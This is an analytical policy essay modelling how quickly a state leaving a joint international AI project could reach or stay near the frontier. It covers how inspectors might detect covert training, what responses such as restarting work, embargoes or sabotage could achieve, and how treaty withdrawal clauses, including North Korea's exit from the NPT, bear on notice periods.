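Here a is the capability the program gains each month from its own research, and G is the capability gap between the program and the leader. Diffusion, the flow of methods from leader to follower, closes a fraction δ of that gap each month, so the program gains more from diffusion when the gap is wide.

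If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed. Starting from a gap of G₀, it is after t months

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)·e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀/a

The ratio u compares what the follower was getting from diffusion with what it was getting from its own research when the leader halted.

Capability is measured here in months of the leader's former progress. A follower that is six months behind and keeping pace has a gap of 6 and a speed of 1, so a + 6δ = 1. Gan takes the second condition, a catch-up time of 12 months, from the AI Futures Project's estimate for China. Both conditions hold when a is about 0.204 and δ is about 0.133, which makes u about 3.9. This means about 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion.

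That is why a six-month lag takes 12 months to close. Six months after the leader halts, the follower is still 1.9 months behind and moving at less than half its old speed. By the end it has nothing left to copy and advances only through its own research.

If diffusion stopped on the day the leader halted, the follower would have to cover the whole gap at 0.204 months per month, which would take about 29 months at constant speed.

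The lag and the catch-up time are both judgments, and small changes to them have large effects on these figures. Gan also tries lags of four and eight months, keeping the catch-up time at 12 months. The last column of the table is calculated from those values.

| Lag when the leader halts | u | Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time | Catch-up time without diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
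| 4 months | 15.8 | 94% | 12 months | 67 months |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 80% | 12 months | 29 months |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 58% | 12 months | 19 months |

The follower with the shortest lag does worst without diffusion. If it was only four months behind and would still need a year to catch up, it must have relied almost entirely on the leader's work. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months between Chinese and American models since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A seven-month lag would give about 23 months without diffusion.

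Gan's fuller version assumes that better models speed up research and that each side's compute doubles every six months. Gan's equations then give a catch-up time of about 20 months without diffusion. Six months is probably too short, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. At that rate, with nothing else changed, the follower would need about 24 months. With no new chips, it would need about 39 months. A defector under embargo would be closer to the case with no new chips than to the other two.

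Partial cuts to diffusion delay the follower much less. In the fuller version, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. The project would have to stop nearly all diffusion to get most of the benefit.

### Following a leader that keeps moving

A joint project would not normally halt because a member had left. If the leader keeps moving at speed ν, Gan shows that the gap settles at

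G* = (ν − a) / δ

With the figures above and ν = 1, the resting gap is six months, so the follower stays as far behind as it started. It would meet a six-month limit indefinitely but would never meet a three-month limit. To reduce the resting gap to three months, it would have to raise its own research speed to about 0.6, roughly three times its original speed.

How many chips that takes depends on how research speed responds to compute. Gan assumes speed rises with the square root of compute, so a program with four times the chips moves twice as fast. Tripling the speed would take nine times the chips.

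It is reasonable to expect speed to rise less than in proportion to research compute, because research groups working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes the same effect in its model of AI progress. The exact exponent, one half, is still an assumption. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow the period of fastest AI progress sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The square root gives a slowdown of only 3.2, just below that interval. A sixfold slowdown would require an exponent of about 0.78.

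Three hypothetical member states illustrate what the square root implies. Each leaves with all of the project's knowledge, including a copy of its best model, so the gap on the day of exit is zero.

### A member that hosts 15% of the compute

The first member keeps 15% of the project's chips and the project keeps 85%. Relative to the undivided project, their research speeds are

√0.15 ≈ 0.39 and √0.85 ≈ 0.92

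The gap grows by the difference between the two rates of progress, about 0.535 months per month. After a year the leaver is about 6.4 months behind, measured in months of progress at the project's old pace. The departure also slows the project, which makes 11.1 months of progress that year instead of 12.

The working definition of breakout time uses a calendar lag instead. Because the project has slowed slightly, 6.4 months of progress at the old pace takes about seven calendar months. About ten months after the exit, the lag passes six months, and it keeps growing.

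So if the stated limit is six months, this member never breaks out, because it starts inside the limit but can't stay there. The other members would want to know how long it will stay inside, and a catch-up time doesn't measure that, because the member has nothing to catch up on at the start.

This calculation assumes that nothing the project learns after the exit reaches the leaver. If diffusion continued at 13.3% a month, after a year the gap would be only 3.2 months, and it would settle at about four months. The leaver, with less than a fifth of the project's chips, would then stay within a six-month limit for as long as diffusion continued.

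Holding both programs' chips constant also understates how far the leaver would fall behind. If the project's compute grew 2.5-fold in the year and the leaver's did not grow, the gap would reach 9.4 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a reason to expect an even larger gap. In its model, experiments yield better methods at a rate that depends on compute, and new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. Over time, progress becomes proportional to the growth of compute, so a program whose compute grows half as fast improves half as fast. A program with a fixed stock of chips would keep slowing down, whereas under Gan's assumptions it never does.

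The evidence for part of this is a comparison of larger and smaller models in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The length of task a model could complete rose fairly steadily with its training compute, but the paper does not present this as decisive. Its main version also leaves out human researchers, which matters a good deal for the next member.

### A member with many researchers and no compute

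The second member contributed people but hosted no chips, so its research speed in Gan's model is zero, however good its staff are. The schedule therefore determines the interval.

Many governments could afford the cluster, so money would not be the main obstacle. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost three to five billion dollars and need 130 to 180 megawatts, but warns that power and cooling equipment can take years to arrive. Suppose the state has its cluster running in 15 months, a typical time for a large one. Its team and data would be ready long before that. It would then need four months for experiments, 290 days for the main run and two months for later training, so it would have its model after about 30 months.

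The state would probably do better than this, because methods improve while it waits. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worth it, and a 290-day run is slightly over that. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. By month 19, when the run would start, the same model would need a fifth of the original compute, provided the state had heard about the improvements. The run would then take less than two months, and the whole schedule about 23 months. If the state could also match xAI's record of four months for building a site of this size, it would finish in about 15 months. Better methods would cut the hosting state's schedule from 14 months to 12.

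All these dates depend on the state being able to get the chips. Under an effective embargo, the schedule has no end date, however good the state's researchers are. Building time determines breakout time only for a state that can buy or smuggle enough hardware.

Even with the chips, the state would then have to keep up with the project, which has lost no compute and is moving at full speed throughout. If the project has two million chips, the state's 100,000 are 5% of that and give it 22% of the project's speed, so the state would fall behind by another nine months every year.

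A large staff could make up for some of this if researchers can replace compute, but the evidence on that is contradictory. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI research with a formula in which output rises with compute to the power 0.2 and with labor to the power 0.8. Doubling the researchers would raise output by about 74%, and doubling the chips by only 15%. With those exponents, a program with a twentieth of the project's chips and the same number of researchers could work at 55% of its speed. But most of those decades came before enormous training runs, and testing a good idea then took much less hardware.

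Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used two models to estimate whether researchers and compute could substitute for each other in recent frontier research, and got opposite answers. In the simpler model, they were readily interchangeable. In the model that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they were almost perfect complements, so extra researchers achieved almost nothing without extra chips. Whitfill and Wu had little data on wages or research compute.

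*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls its findings inconclusive and suggests cheaper ways to learn more, such as asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. A joint project could put those questions to its own managers before deciding which members to worry about.

Until there are better answers, it seems safest to assume that researchers can get more out of a small stock of chips but can't substitute for chips. This member would then be a modest threat alone, but it could do far more with a second defector that had seized a data center and had too few people to run it.

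### A member that hosts half

If the third member takes half the chips, both programs run at √0.5, or 71%, of the old speed, so neither gains on the other. Each makes about 8.5 months of progress in a year, where the undivided project would have made 12.

The leaver is level with the remaining project from the first day, so its breakout time is zero for any stated lag. "Defector" here means little more than the half that announced the split. The members would do better to ask whether either program could gain a decisive lead. Small differences in hardware wouldn't produce one quickly. With 60% of the compute against 40%, the larger program would gain only 1.7 months on the smaller one each year.

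Whether the remaining members stay together could matter more. Under Forethought's design, the US would be this member, and eight other founders would share the rest. Together they would match the US, but if they split into eight national programs, each with a sixteenth of the original compute, each would run at a quarter of the original project's speed, and the US would gain 5.5 months on them every year.

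The same draft allows a single other country to host the entire non-American half. That country would have enough chips to match the US but perhaps not enough staff, so it might spend its first months recruiting while the US carried on.

### The first member again, with the project paused

Now suppose that the remaining project has stopped developing stronger models, perhaps under a wider agreement, when the member with 15% of the compute leaves. The member starts level with the project and advances at 0.39 times the project's old pace. It takes the lead with its first improvement, and after a year its lead equals 4.6 months of progress at that old pace.

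If the project then restarted with its 85%, it would close the gap by about half a month each month and catch up in a little under nine months, assuming neither side copied from the other. So a member that is no threat to a project running at full speed can hold the lead for more than a year and a half if the project pauses for a year.

That assumes a steady pace. In Gan's fuller version, where AI speeds up its own development, a pause might stop development halfway between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. A state that then left with 15% of the leader's chips and got no new ones would reach Top-Expert-Dominating AI in about eight months, while a leader working at full speed would take three.

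If this member left without a copy of the model and had to start six months behind the paused project, Gan's catch-up formula would apply directly, with a = 0.39. The member would need a little over eight months to catch up if diffusion continued at 13.3% a month, and about 15½ months if it stopped.

### How much each input moves the answer

The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time for the member with 15% of the compute. The baseline is a second program that shared no methods and started work at once.

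| Change | Position after a year, at the old pace | Time within a six-month calendar lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 months behind | 10 months |
| Speed rises with compute to the power 0.2 | 3.4 months behind | 20 months |
| Speed rises with compute to the power 0.78 | 7.8 months behind | 8 months |
| Leaver loses four months restarting the site | 8.0 months behind | 7 months |
| Project's compute grows 2.5-fold, leaver's doesn't | 9.4 months behind | 10 months |
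| Leaver starts six months behind | 12.4 months behind | None |
| Diffusion of 6.6% a month | 4.4 months behind | 17 months |
| Diffusion of 13.3% a month | 3.2 months behind | No limit |
| Project pauses | 4.6 months ahead | No limit |

Some of these inputs are easy to know. The treaty would fix each member's share of the chips, and outsiders can measure how fast the chip supply grows. They can also estimate the starting lag of a member that takes no weights by comparing released models, though estimates for open-weight models range from four months (Epoch AI) to eight (CAISI).

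The exponent, the diffusion rate and the time lost to restarting are assumptions, because nobody has split a frontier program in two and measured each half's progress. The AI Futures Project says that most of the uncertainty in its sixfold estimate comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today, so even a careful analyst can't yet narrow the exponent much.

Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.78 adds only 1.4 months to the gap after a year, because a higher exponent also slows the remaining project. Lowering it to 0.2 helps the leaver more, but that value comes from the five-decade average and probably understates how much today's research depends on large experiments.

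The remaining project's behavior has the largest effect in the table. If it pauses, the leaver goes from 6.4 months behind to 4.6 months ahead, a change of 11 months. But the members would at least know about their own pause and could end it.

Of the inputs that can't be observed directly, diffusion affects the estimate most. Its effect is moderate in the first year but decisive later, because it determines whether the gap settles at about four months or widens without limit. It also accounts for the difference between 12 and 29 months in the catch-up formula.

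The leakage rate is also hard to estimate. The figure of 13.3% a month comes from judgments about American and Chinese companies. A defector's staff would have friends still in the joint project, who might tell them more than American researchers tell Chinese ones. The joint project might equally well tighten its security after the exit, which could cut leakage severalfold by the AI Futures Project's estimates.

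If this member is level with the project when it leaves, and the project keeps working, the member would stay within six months of the frontier for an estimated seven to 20 months without diffusion, and perhaps indefinitely with it. For the member without compute, an estimate of research speed is of little use until we know whether it can get chips.

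## How much warning the remaining members need

A member that leaves with 15% of the compute could stay near the frontier for most of a year, or longer if methods keep leaking to it. In that time its former partners have to notice what it is doing, agree on an answer and make the answer work. They have enough warning only if

breakout time > detection + decision + effective response

Nuclear negotiators apply the same test when they ask for timely warning. Gan notes that a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify START, the strategic arms treaty with the Soviet Union, separated similar steps: collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

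The remaining members need enough warning for their response to take effect in time. Suppose a project has paused halfway between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. A state that left with 15% of the leader's chips would need about eight months to reach Top-Expert-Dominating AI, while the project would need about three at full speed. The project therefore has to be back at full speed within about five months of the state's departure. If the members took two months to notice the departure, one to agree on a response and one to restart, they would finish a month ahead of the defector. Two more months of delay at any step would put them a month behind.

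The remaining members know immediately if a state leaves openly. If it works in secret, breakout time begins with the first forbidden act, and most of it may pass before the members detect the work. A fixed end date for the pause limits the damage. With three months of the pause left, the members can lose at most three months, even if inspectors find nothing.

### Noticing an undeclared program

Nobody has measured how long it would take to notice undeclared AI training, so any figure for detection time is an assumption. Recent research gives some idea of which programs are easiest to find.

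*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on training that uses thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centers do what their owners say and that there are no undeclared ones. The paper identifies six largely independent ways to check. The three hardware methods are security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The three that rely on people are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

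The methods that rely on people could start soonest because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues can't say how well these methods would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The researchers expect that states could get around the hardware methods until engineers make substantial progress on them.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could detect most facilities with about 10,000 H100 equivalents or more, mainly from satellite images, if nobody was trying to hide them. Detection gets much harder below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000 figure rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

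A site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, and one with 100,000 would need 290 days. A program small enough to escape notice would therefore struggle to keep up with the frontier. It could still run many copies of a model it already had, and better methods will reduce the number of chips needed for a given result.

The Plan A team thinks a program using the 1.5% of chips the two governments couldn't trace would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten. A comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gives the modelers' best guess that a covert project has about a 10% chance of reaching Top-Expert-Dominating AI undetected before 2040. They put the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then at about 50%. If they are right, open collapse is a bigger danger than secret cheating, and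 better detection wouldn't prevent a collapse.

A joint project makes a member's secret program easier to detect in some ways. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists common objections to the idea that a company could keep AI-driven AI research secret, including that the risk of a leak rises with the number of people who know and that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out. In a joint project, a state planning a serious program of its own would also need some of the staff it had placed there. Their foreign colleagues would notice if they left or lost interest in their work, though this would be grounds for suspicion and hardly proof.

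### Possible responses

The table compares the main responses. The entries are rough judgments, since nobody has used any of these measures against a state leaving a joint AI project.

| Response | Could begin within | Would affect the contest | Main reason to hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume a paused project | Days to months | As soon as research restarts | Brings back the danger the pause was meant to reduce |
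| Speed up a running project | Days | Over months | Takes chips from customers or safety work |
| Refuse to renew chip licenses | A week or so | At once, until the host breaks the lock | Sets a precedent for switching off members |
| Stop chip deliveries | Days | After about a year | Lost sales |
| Cut off model access | A day | Over months | Harms firms and hospitals that use the model |
| Trade sanctions | Weeks | Over years | Harms the members' own economies |
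| Sabotage or attack | Hours to weeks, if prepared | At once | Could start a war with a former partner |

If a state defects during a pause, the most direct response is for the remaining members to resume work. But if devices inside the chips enforce the limits, the members must first unlock their own chips, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns of this delay. A project could avoid the delay by arranging beforehand for the members to release the locks together.

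A project already running can speed up by moving chips from other work. In Gan's example, a laboratory at full speed uses 50% of its compute for research on stronger models, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers. If it moved that 45% to research, it would work about 38% faster, assuming again that speed rises with the square root of compute. To go faster still, it would need new data centers, and even the quickest one so far took about four months to build, by Finke's figures.

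The remaining members can quickly order a stop to chip deliveries, but the order takes effect slowly because installed chips keep running. Suppose the project's compute grows 2.5-fold a year. If the member with 15% could expand at the same rate, it would stay within six months of the frontier for a little over 11 months. With no new chips, it would stay within that range for about 10 months. Gan finds a similarly small effect for a follower chasing a leader that has stopped. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to only 13.3 months.

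The defector will also adapt to export controls. Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that American controls had left Chinese AI companies with far less compute than their rivals, and that the Chinese companies had responded by finding ways to do more with what they had. A small defector would have fewer engineers to do this but the same incentive.

Cutting off model access stops the defector from using the project's best model as a teacher or assistant, but the state keeps the methods its staff remember and any weights it has already copied. The cutoff therefore only partly reduces diffusion, and partial reductions don't delay the defector much. In Gan's simpler formula, reducing the diffusion rate by 10% adds about 0.6 months to a 12-month catch-up.

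Broader sanctions are probably too slow to stop a breakout. In 2024, two years after losing Western parts and support, Russian airlines were carrying about as many passengers as before the invasion of Ukraine. Sanctions might still deter a government that expected them to last a decade, especially one leaving over money or a lost vote.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose threatening rival AI projects with sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs to strikes on data centers. They think this sabotage would be relatively easy. They consider preparing the cyberattacks a well-defined technical task, but they see no clear solution to the open-ended problems of watching rival projects and deciding what should trigger an attack. They therefore want governments to agree in advance on an escalation ladder, a known sequence of steps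 from mild to severe.

A threat to attack a laboratory is less believable between allies than between rivals. Britain might well believe that the US would sabotage a Chinese laboratory, but it could reasonably doubt that Canada and the Netherlands would attack a British one. The two countries might find a cyberattack more acceptable than a missile, but its effect might last only until engineers repaired the damage.

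The remaining members can take longer to agree on a response than to carry it out. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, without saying what should follow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure short of destruction, and under Forethought's draft for a joint project, the US could block any vote to enforce the agreement. Even a willing majority might spend weeks arguing over whether a suspicious site was a breach. The members could save that time by deciding beforehand which findings would trigger which response, and letting the milder responses start automatically.

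### Why a believable restart can deter

If a state expects a prompt response, it may never try to break out. Gan models this as a game between two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. Each would like to advance in secret while the other pauses. If both advance in secret, they are back in an expensive and dangerous race.

Suppose one country cheats and a second country finds out in time. The second country can keep waiting, which lets the cheater take control of the technology, or restart its own program, which makes a catastrophe more likely. If it would rather race than wait, its threat to restart is believable. The cheater then gains nothing from being first and ends up in the race that both countries wanted to avoid.

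The table gives the value of each outcome to one of the countries in Gan's main example.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These values come from invented inputs. A country gets 1 for surviving and 4 more for full control of the technology, or 2 more if control is shared. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

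A secret advance is worth 3.2 if nobody finds it in time and 1.0 if somebody does. If the chance of timely detection is q, a cheating state's expected payoff is 3.2 − 2.2q. This falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when q is about 32%. Inspectors can therefore deter a cautious, calculating government even if they miss most violations.

A government that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. So monitoring that is good enough to deter can still be far too weak to rely on if deterrence fails, for instance because a leader is reckless or values control more than assumed. To cut the chance of success to 10%, inspectors would have to find violations about six times as fast.

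Monitoring also costs money, and each country will pay no more than it gains from the agreement. In the example, a country gains 1.5 by pausing with its rival instead of racing. At the assumed price, that would buy inspectors who need 18 months on average to find a violation. Their chance of finding one reaches 32% after 6.89 months, a period Gan calls the critical window. If a cheat could catch up sooner, either the inspectors would be too slow to deter it or the countries would refuse to pay for better ones.

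Two countries that pass this test still might not cooperate, because racing is also a stable outcome. The model leaves out false alarms and the secrets inspectors might learn, both of which would make monitoring less attractive.

The threat to restart becomes less believable as the race becomes more dangerous. Gan also tries the much higher risks implied by the project's model of AI progress, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both sides race from the start. At that risk, the leader would rather let a cheater win than join the race, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, and after about six months the threat becomes believable. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4, when the window becomes too small. With much lower risks, the threat is believable immediately, but the countries gain so little from pausing that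 they will pay very little for inspections.

### How the warning shrinks during a pause

In Gan's main example, a pause stops research on stronger models, but both countries keep adding chips. Compute doubles every six months, and the follower begins six months behind. A country that starts cheating after two years therefore has more compute than one that starts on the first day, and it has the same amount of research left to do. The last column shows how slow inspectors could be and still deter cheating.

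| Months into the pause | Time to catch the frozen leader | Average time inspectors may take to find a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

The countries will pay for inspectors who take 18 months to detect cheating, but not for faster ones. They reach that limit in month 18.9, and after that the agreement can no longer sustain itself, even though neither side has visibly gained on the other. A fixed detection deadline fails for the same reason. If a follower starts cheating a year into the pause and inspectors find out ten months later, the inspectors have met a one-year deadline, but the follower has already overtaken the leader.

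Each month that members spend unlocking chips or arguing before they restart shortens the pause by about four months. If restarting takes one month, the agreement can last until month 14.8, and if it takes two, only until month 10.9. If monitoring were half the price, the agreement could last nearly 32 months, but at double the price it could never start.

The members can also make the agreement more valuable by requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, if inspectors can confirm it. Cooperation would then be safer, and both sides would give up more to protect it. Gan estimates that this would extend the agreement to month 25.5.

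These dates come from one invented example and don't forecast how long a treaty would last. Being overtaken may not be decisive, since in the same example a leader that waits out a three-year pause still reaches the final milestone first. More generally, though, a cheat that gains chips and uses them needs less time to cover the same distance.

Near equals have even less time. The 12-month catch-up time assumes that the follower progresses mostly by copying, which slows as it approaches a leader that has stopped. A follower with as much compute as the leader does not slow down this way. If it starts six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two could not sustain a pause at the original price, but they could at half that price, because the critical window would fall to 3.45 months.

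Members of a joint project are probably closer to this case than to the main example, because they already share methods. By the square-root rule, a member with 15% of the chips could do research at 42% of the speed of a project with the other 85%. Gan tests a follower with that research speed. Starting six months behind, it catches a paused leader in 7.6 months, and the agreement lasts only two and a half months. A member with a copy of the latest model would start level and take the lead at once. Its partners would then have to estimate how soon that lead could become decisive.

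### What stored-up compute could do

In Gan's example, the warning time falls from a year to about six months over two years. Forethought's Tom Davidson worries about a much larger fall under Plan A, where the two countries keep building data centers for a decade while they hold back AI research. He expects the world's compute to grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, someone could use all of that compute to build AI that improves itself.

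Davidson assumes that ten times the compute makes this process five times as fast. Each further tenfold increase multiplies the speed by five again, so 100 times the compute makes it 25 times as fast, and 10,000 times the compute makes it about 600 times as fast. The table applies this assumption, and two other estimates of the effect of a tenfold increase, to a surge that would have taken a year in 2030.

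| Speed-up from ten times the compute | A year's surge in 2033 | A year's surge in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (the square root) | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 5-fold (Forethought) | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 6-fold (AI Futures Project) | 10 days | 7 hours |

None of these intervals would leave time for ordinary diplomacy, and by 2040 governments would hardly have time to call a meeting. Davidson adds that the deal would build up a stock of banned methods, because under Plan A companies may study new techniques but have to publish them, and regulators ban the dangerous ones. A defector could start using the banned methods immediately. If each side feared that the other was about to do so, it would have a reason to move first.

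The figures depend on extrapolating a rule of thumb very far. For instance, the AI Futures Project's sixfold estimate is for a single tenfold cut in compute, so it is weak evidence about what happens when compute rises 10,000-fold.

The objection that some experiments take a week however many chips are available could also matter a great deal. If a tenth of the year's work has to happen at its normal pace and the rest runs 600 times as fast, the surge takes about 37 days instead of 14 hours. If only a hundredth has to happen at its normal pace, the surge takes about four days.

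The objection is probably right that a year of progress won't happen in an afternoon, but it doesn't show that it would still take a full year. Even 37 days might not be enough for several governments to detect a breach, agree on what it means and respond. AI systems could also find ways around some of the slow steps, for example by learning more from small experiments.

Members of a paused joint project could avoid much of this problem by limiting new data centers as well as research. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project suggests studying a version of Plan A that controls compute instead of methods, which it thinks would be easier to enforce. Stored-up compute is less of a risk to a running project because the project is already using its chips for research.

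### What changes in a joint project

Gan's game describes two rivals in a pause, so its dates can't be applied directly to members of one project. The two cases differ most if the project is still running, because the remaining members then have nothing to restart. A small member that leaves falls behind from the first day unless it keeps receiving new methods. Continuing the project is a credible response because it requires no vote and adds no new risk.

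A state that leaves openly can also lose its share of the project's benefits. In the game's units, a secret advance that draws no response is worth 0.7 more than cooperation. If losing the project's models, chips and research would set a departing state back by more than 0.7, it would be worse off leaving even if its former partners did nothing else. A state that cheats in secret keeps those benefits until it is caught, so exclusion deters open exit better than secret cheating.

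Having several members makes other responses harder. A state facing a single rival suffers the full consequences of failing to respond, but each member of a nine-member project can hope that the others will pay for sanctions or risk carrying out sabotage. An embargo is especially fragile because one uncooperative chip supplier could undermine it.

How much warning the members need also depends on what they are trying to prevent. If they fear only that a small member will keep up with a running project, they can take months to decide. If they fear a dangerous capability that the leaver's copied model already has, the breakout time is zero and any response after exit would be too late, so they would have to prevent that state from ever getting the weights.

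If the US left Forethought's project with half the compute, the other founders' most useful response would be to stay together. If they split into eight national programs, they would fall about 5.5 months further behind the US each year. If a six-month lead were decisive, they would have about 13 months to rebuild a common program. They would spend most of that time negotiating who hosts the machines, who pays and who is in charge, unless they had settled those questions before the US left.

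## Notice periods, exit terms and the price of tying members down

A treaty can require a state to announce its departure and return project assets before it leaves, which gives the remaining members some time to respond in advance. Such terms help only if the departing state obeys them, and strict terms may deter states from joining.

### What treaty law allows

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets default rules for agreements between states. The US has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. A state may leave a treaty as its terms allow, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice.

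Forethought's draft for a joint AI project has no exit clause, so the default rules on withdrawal would apply. A founding member that wanted to leave would either have no lawful way to do so or have to wait a year, and its lawyers could spend months arguing over which was the case.

The Convention also lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks this might apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But negotiators who had discussed that danger would have foreseen it, so a government that wants to be able to leave for this reason should insist on a clause allowing it.

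Most arms control treaties have a withdrawal clause. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party judges for itself whether the events are extraordinary, but they must relate to the subject of the treaty, and it must describe them to the other members and the UN Security Council.

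| Agreement | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation Treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events |
| INF Treaty on medium-range missiles | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 1 year | Not in a party's first three years |
| Vienna Convention default | At least 12 months | Only if a right to leave exists |

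Secondary accounts sometimes get these periods wrong. Finke's survey, for instance, gives six months for the Nonproliferation Treaty.

### North Korea's one-day notice

North Korea is the only state to have used the Nonproliferation Treaty's exit clause. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of sites North Korea had closed to it. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would withdraw. In June, after talks with the US, it "suspended the effectuation" of its withdrawal. By North Korea's count, one day of the notice period was left, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported ten years later.

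A 1994 deal with the US froze North Korea's reactor and put about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs, under IAEA seal. The deal collapsed in late 2002. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) informed the agency's board on 30 December that North Korea had disabled the seals and cameras at its nuclear sites. North Korea had ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on the 31st, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. North Korea planned to restart the reactor within one to two months.

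North Korea did not announce its exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 10 January 2003. In a statement reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2003), it declared an "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal. It claimed to have already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but has no provision for suspending one and resuming it a decade later. If North Korea had in effect revoked its notice in 1993, it had to give its partners a new one and remained a member until April 2003. The legal question made little practical difference. By the time North Korea announced its exit, it had the fuel rods and a plant to extract the plutonium, and there were no inspectors in the country. It tested its first bomb in October 2006, 45 months after the announcement, so proper notice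 would have covered only the first three of those months.

The first notice was more useful because it gave Washington three months to negotiate while inspectors were still in the country. The second came after the steps that mattered. A member of a joint AI project could likewise wait to give notice until it had copied the weights and trained a local crew to run its data center.

Drafters can close some of these gaps. They could provide that a suspended notice lapses, so a state that changes its mind again has to restart the full notice period. They could also list acts that count as withdrawal regardless of what the state announces, such as locking the project's staff out of a data center. The other members could then respond at once instead of waiting for formal notice.

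### Twelve months or four

Two proposals set out exit terms for AI in some detail. Both concern agreements to limit AI, not joint projects to build it.

Under MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a departing state must use its twelve months' notice to send abroad or permanently disable every cluster with more than 16 H100 equivalents, along with any equipment for making advanced chips. Other members supervise the work, aiming to certify that the state cannot develop dangerous AI after it leaves. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

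Other terms in the draft are meant to stop members from building up the means to leave. A member may buy chip-making equipment only if the agreement's Executive Council consents unanimously, after weighing the risk that the buyer will withdraw. The council may also cap global AI chip production so that nobody can stockpile enough for a quick breakout.

A state that has left is still forbidden to do dangerous AI work. If it tries, members are allowed to sabotage its program, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centers. As a precedent, MIRI cites the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, even though North Korea had already declared its withdrawal from the Nonproliferation Treaty. But those sanctions rested on the Council's authority over every UN member, so they are weak evidence that a treaty can bind a state that has left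 it. MIRI's researchers also concede that the sanctions did not stop North Korea.

The ban has a firmer legal basis against former members than against states that never joined. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty can't create duties for an outsider without its consent, so MIRI has to justify action against outsiders as self-defense. A state that joins agrees to a ban that outlasts its membership, and so takes on a lasting legal duty it could have avoided by staying out.

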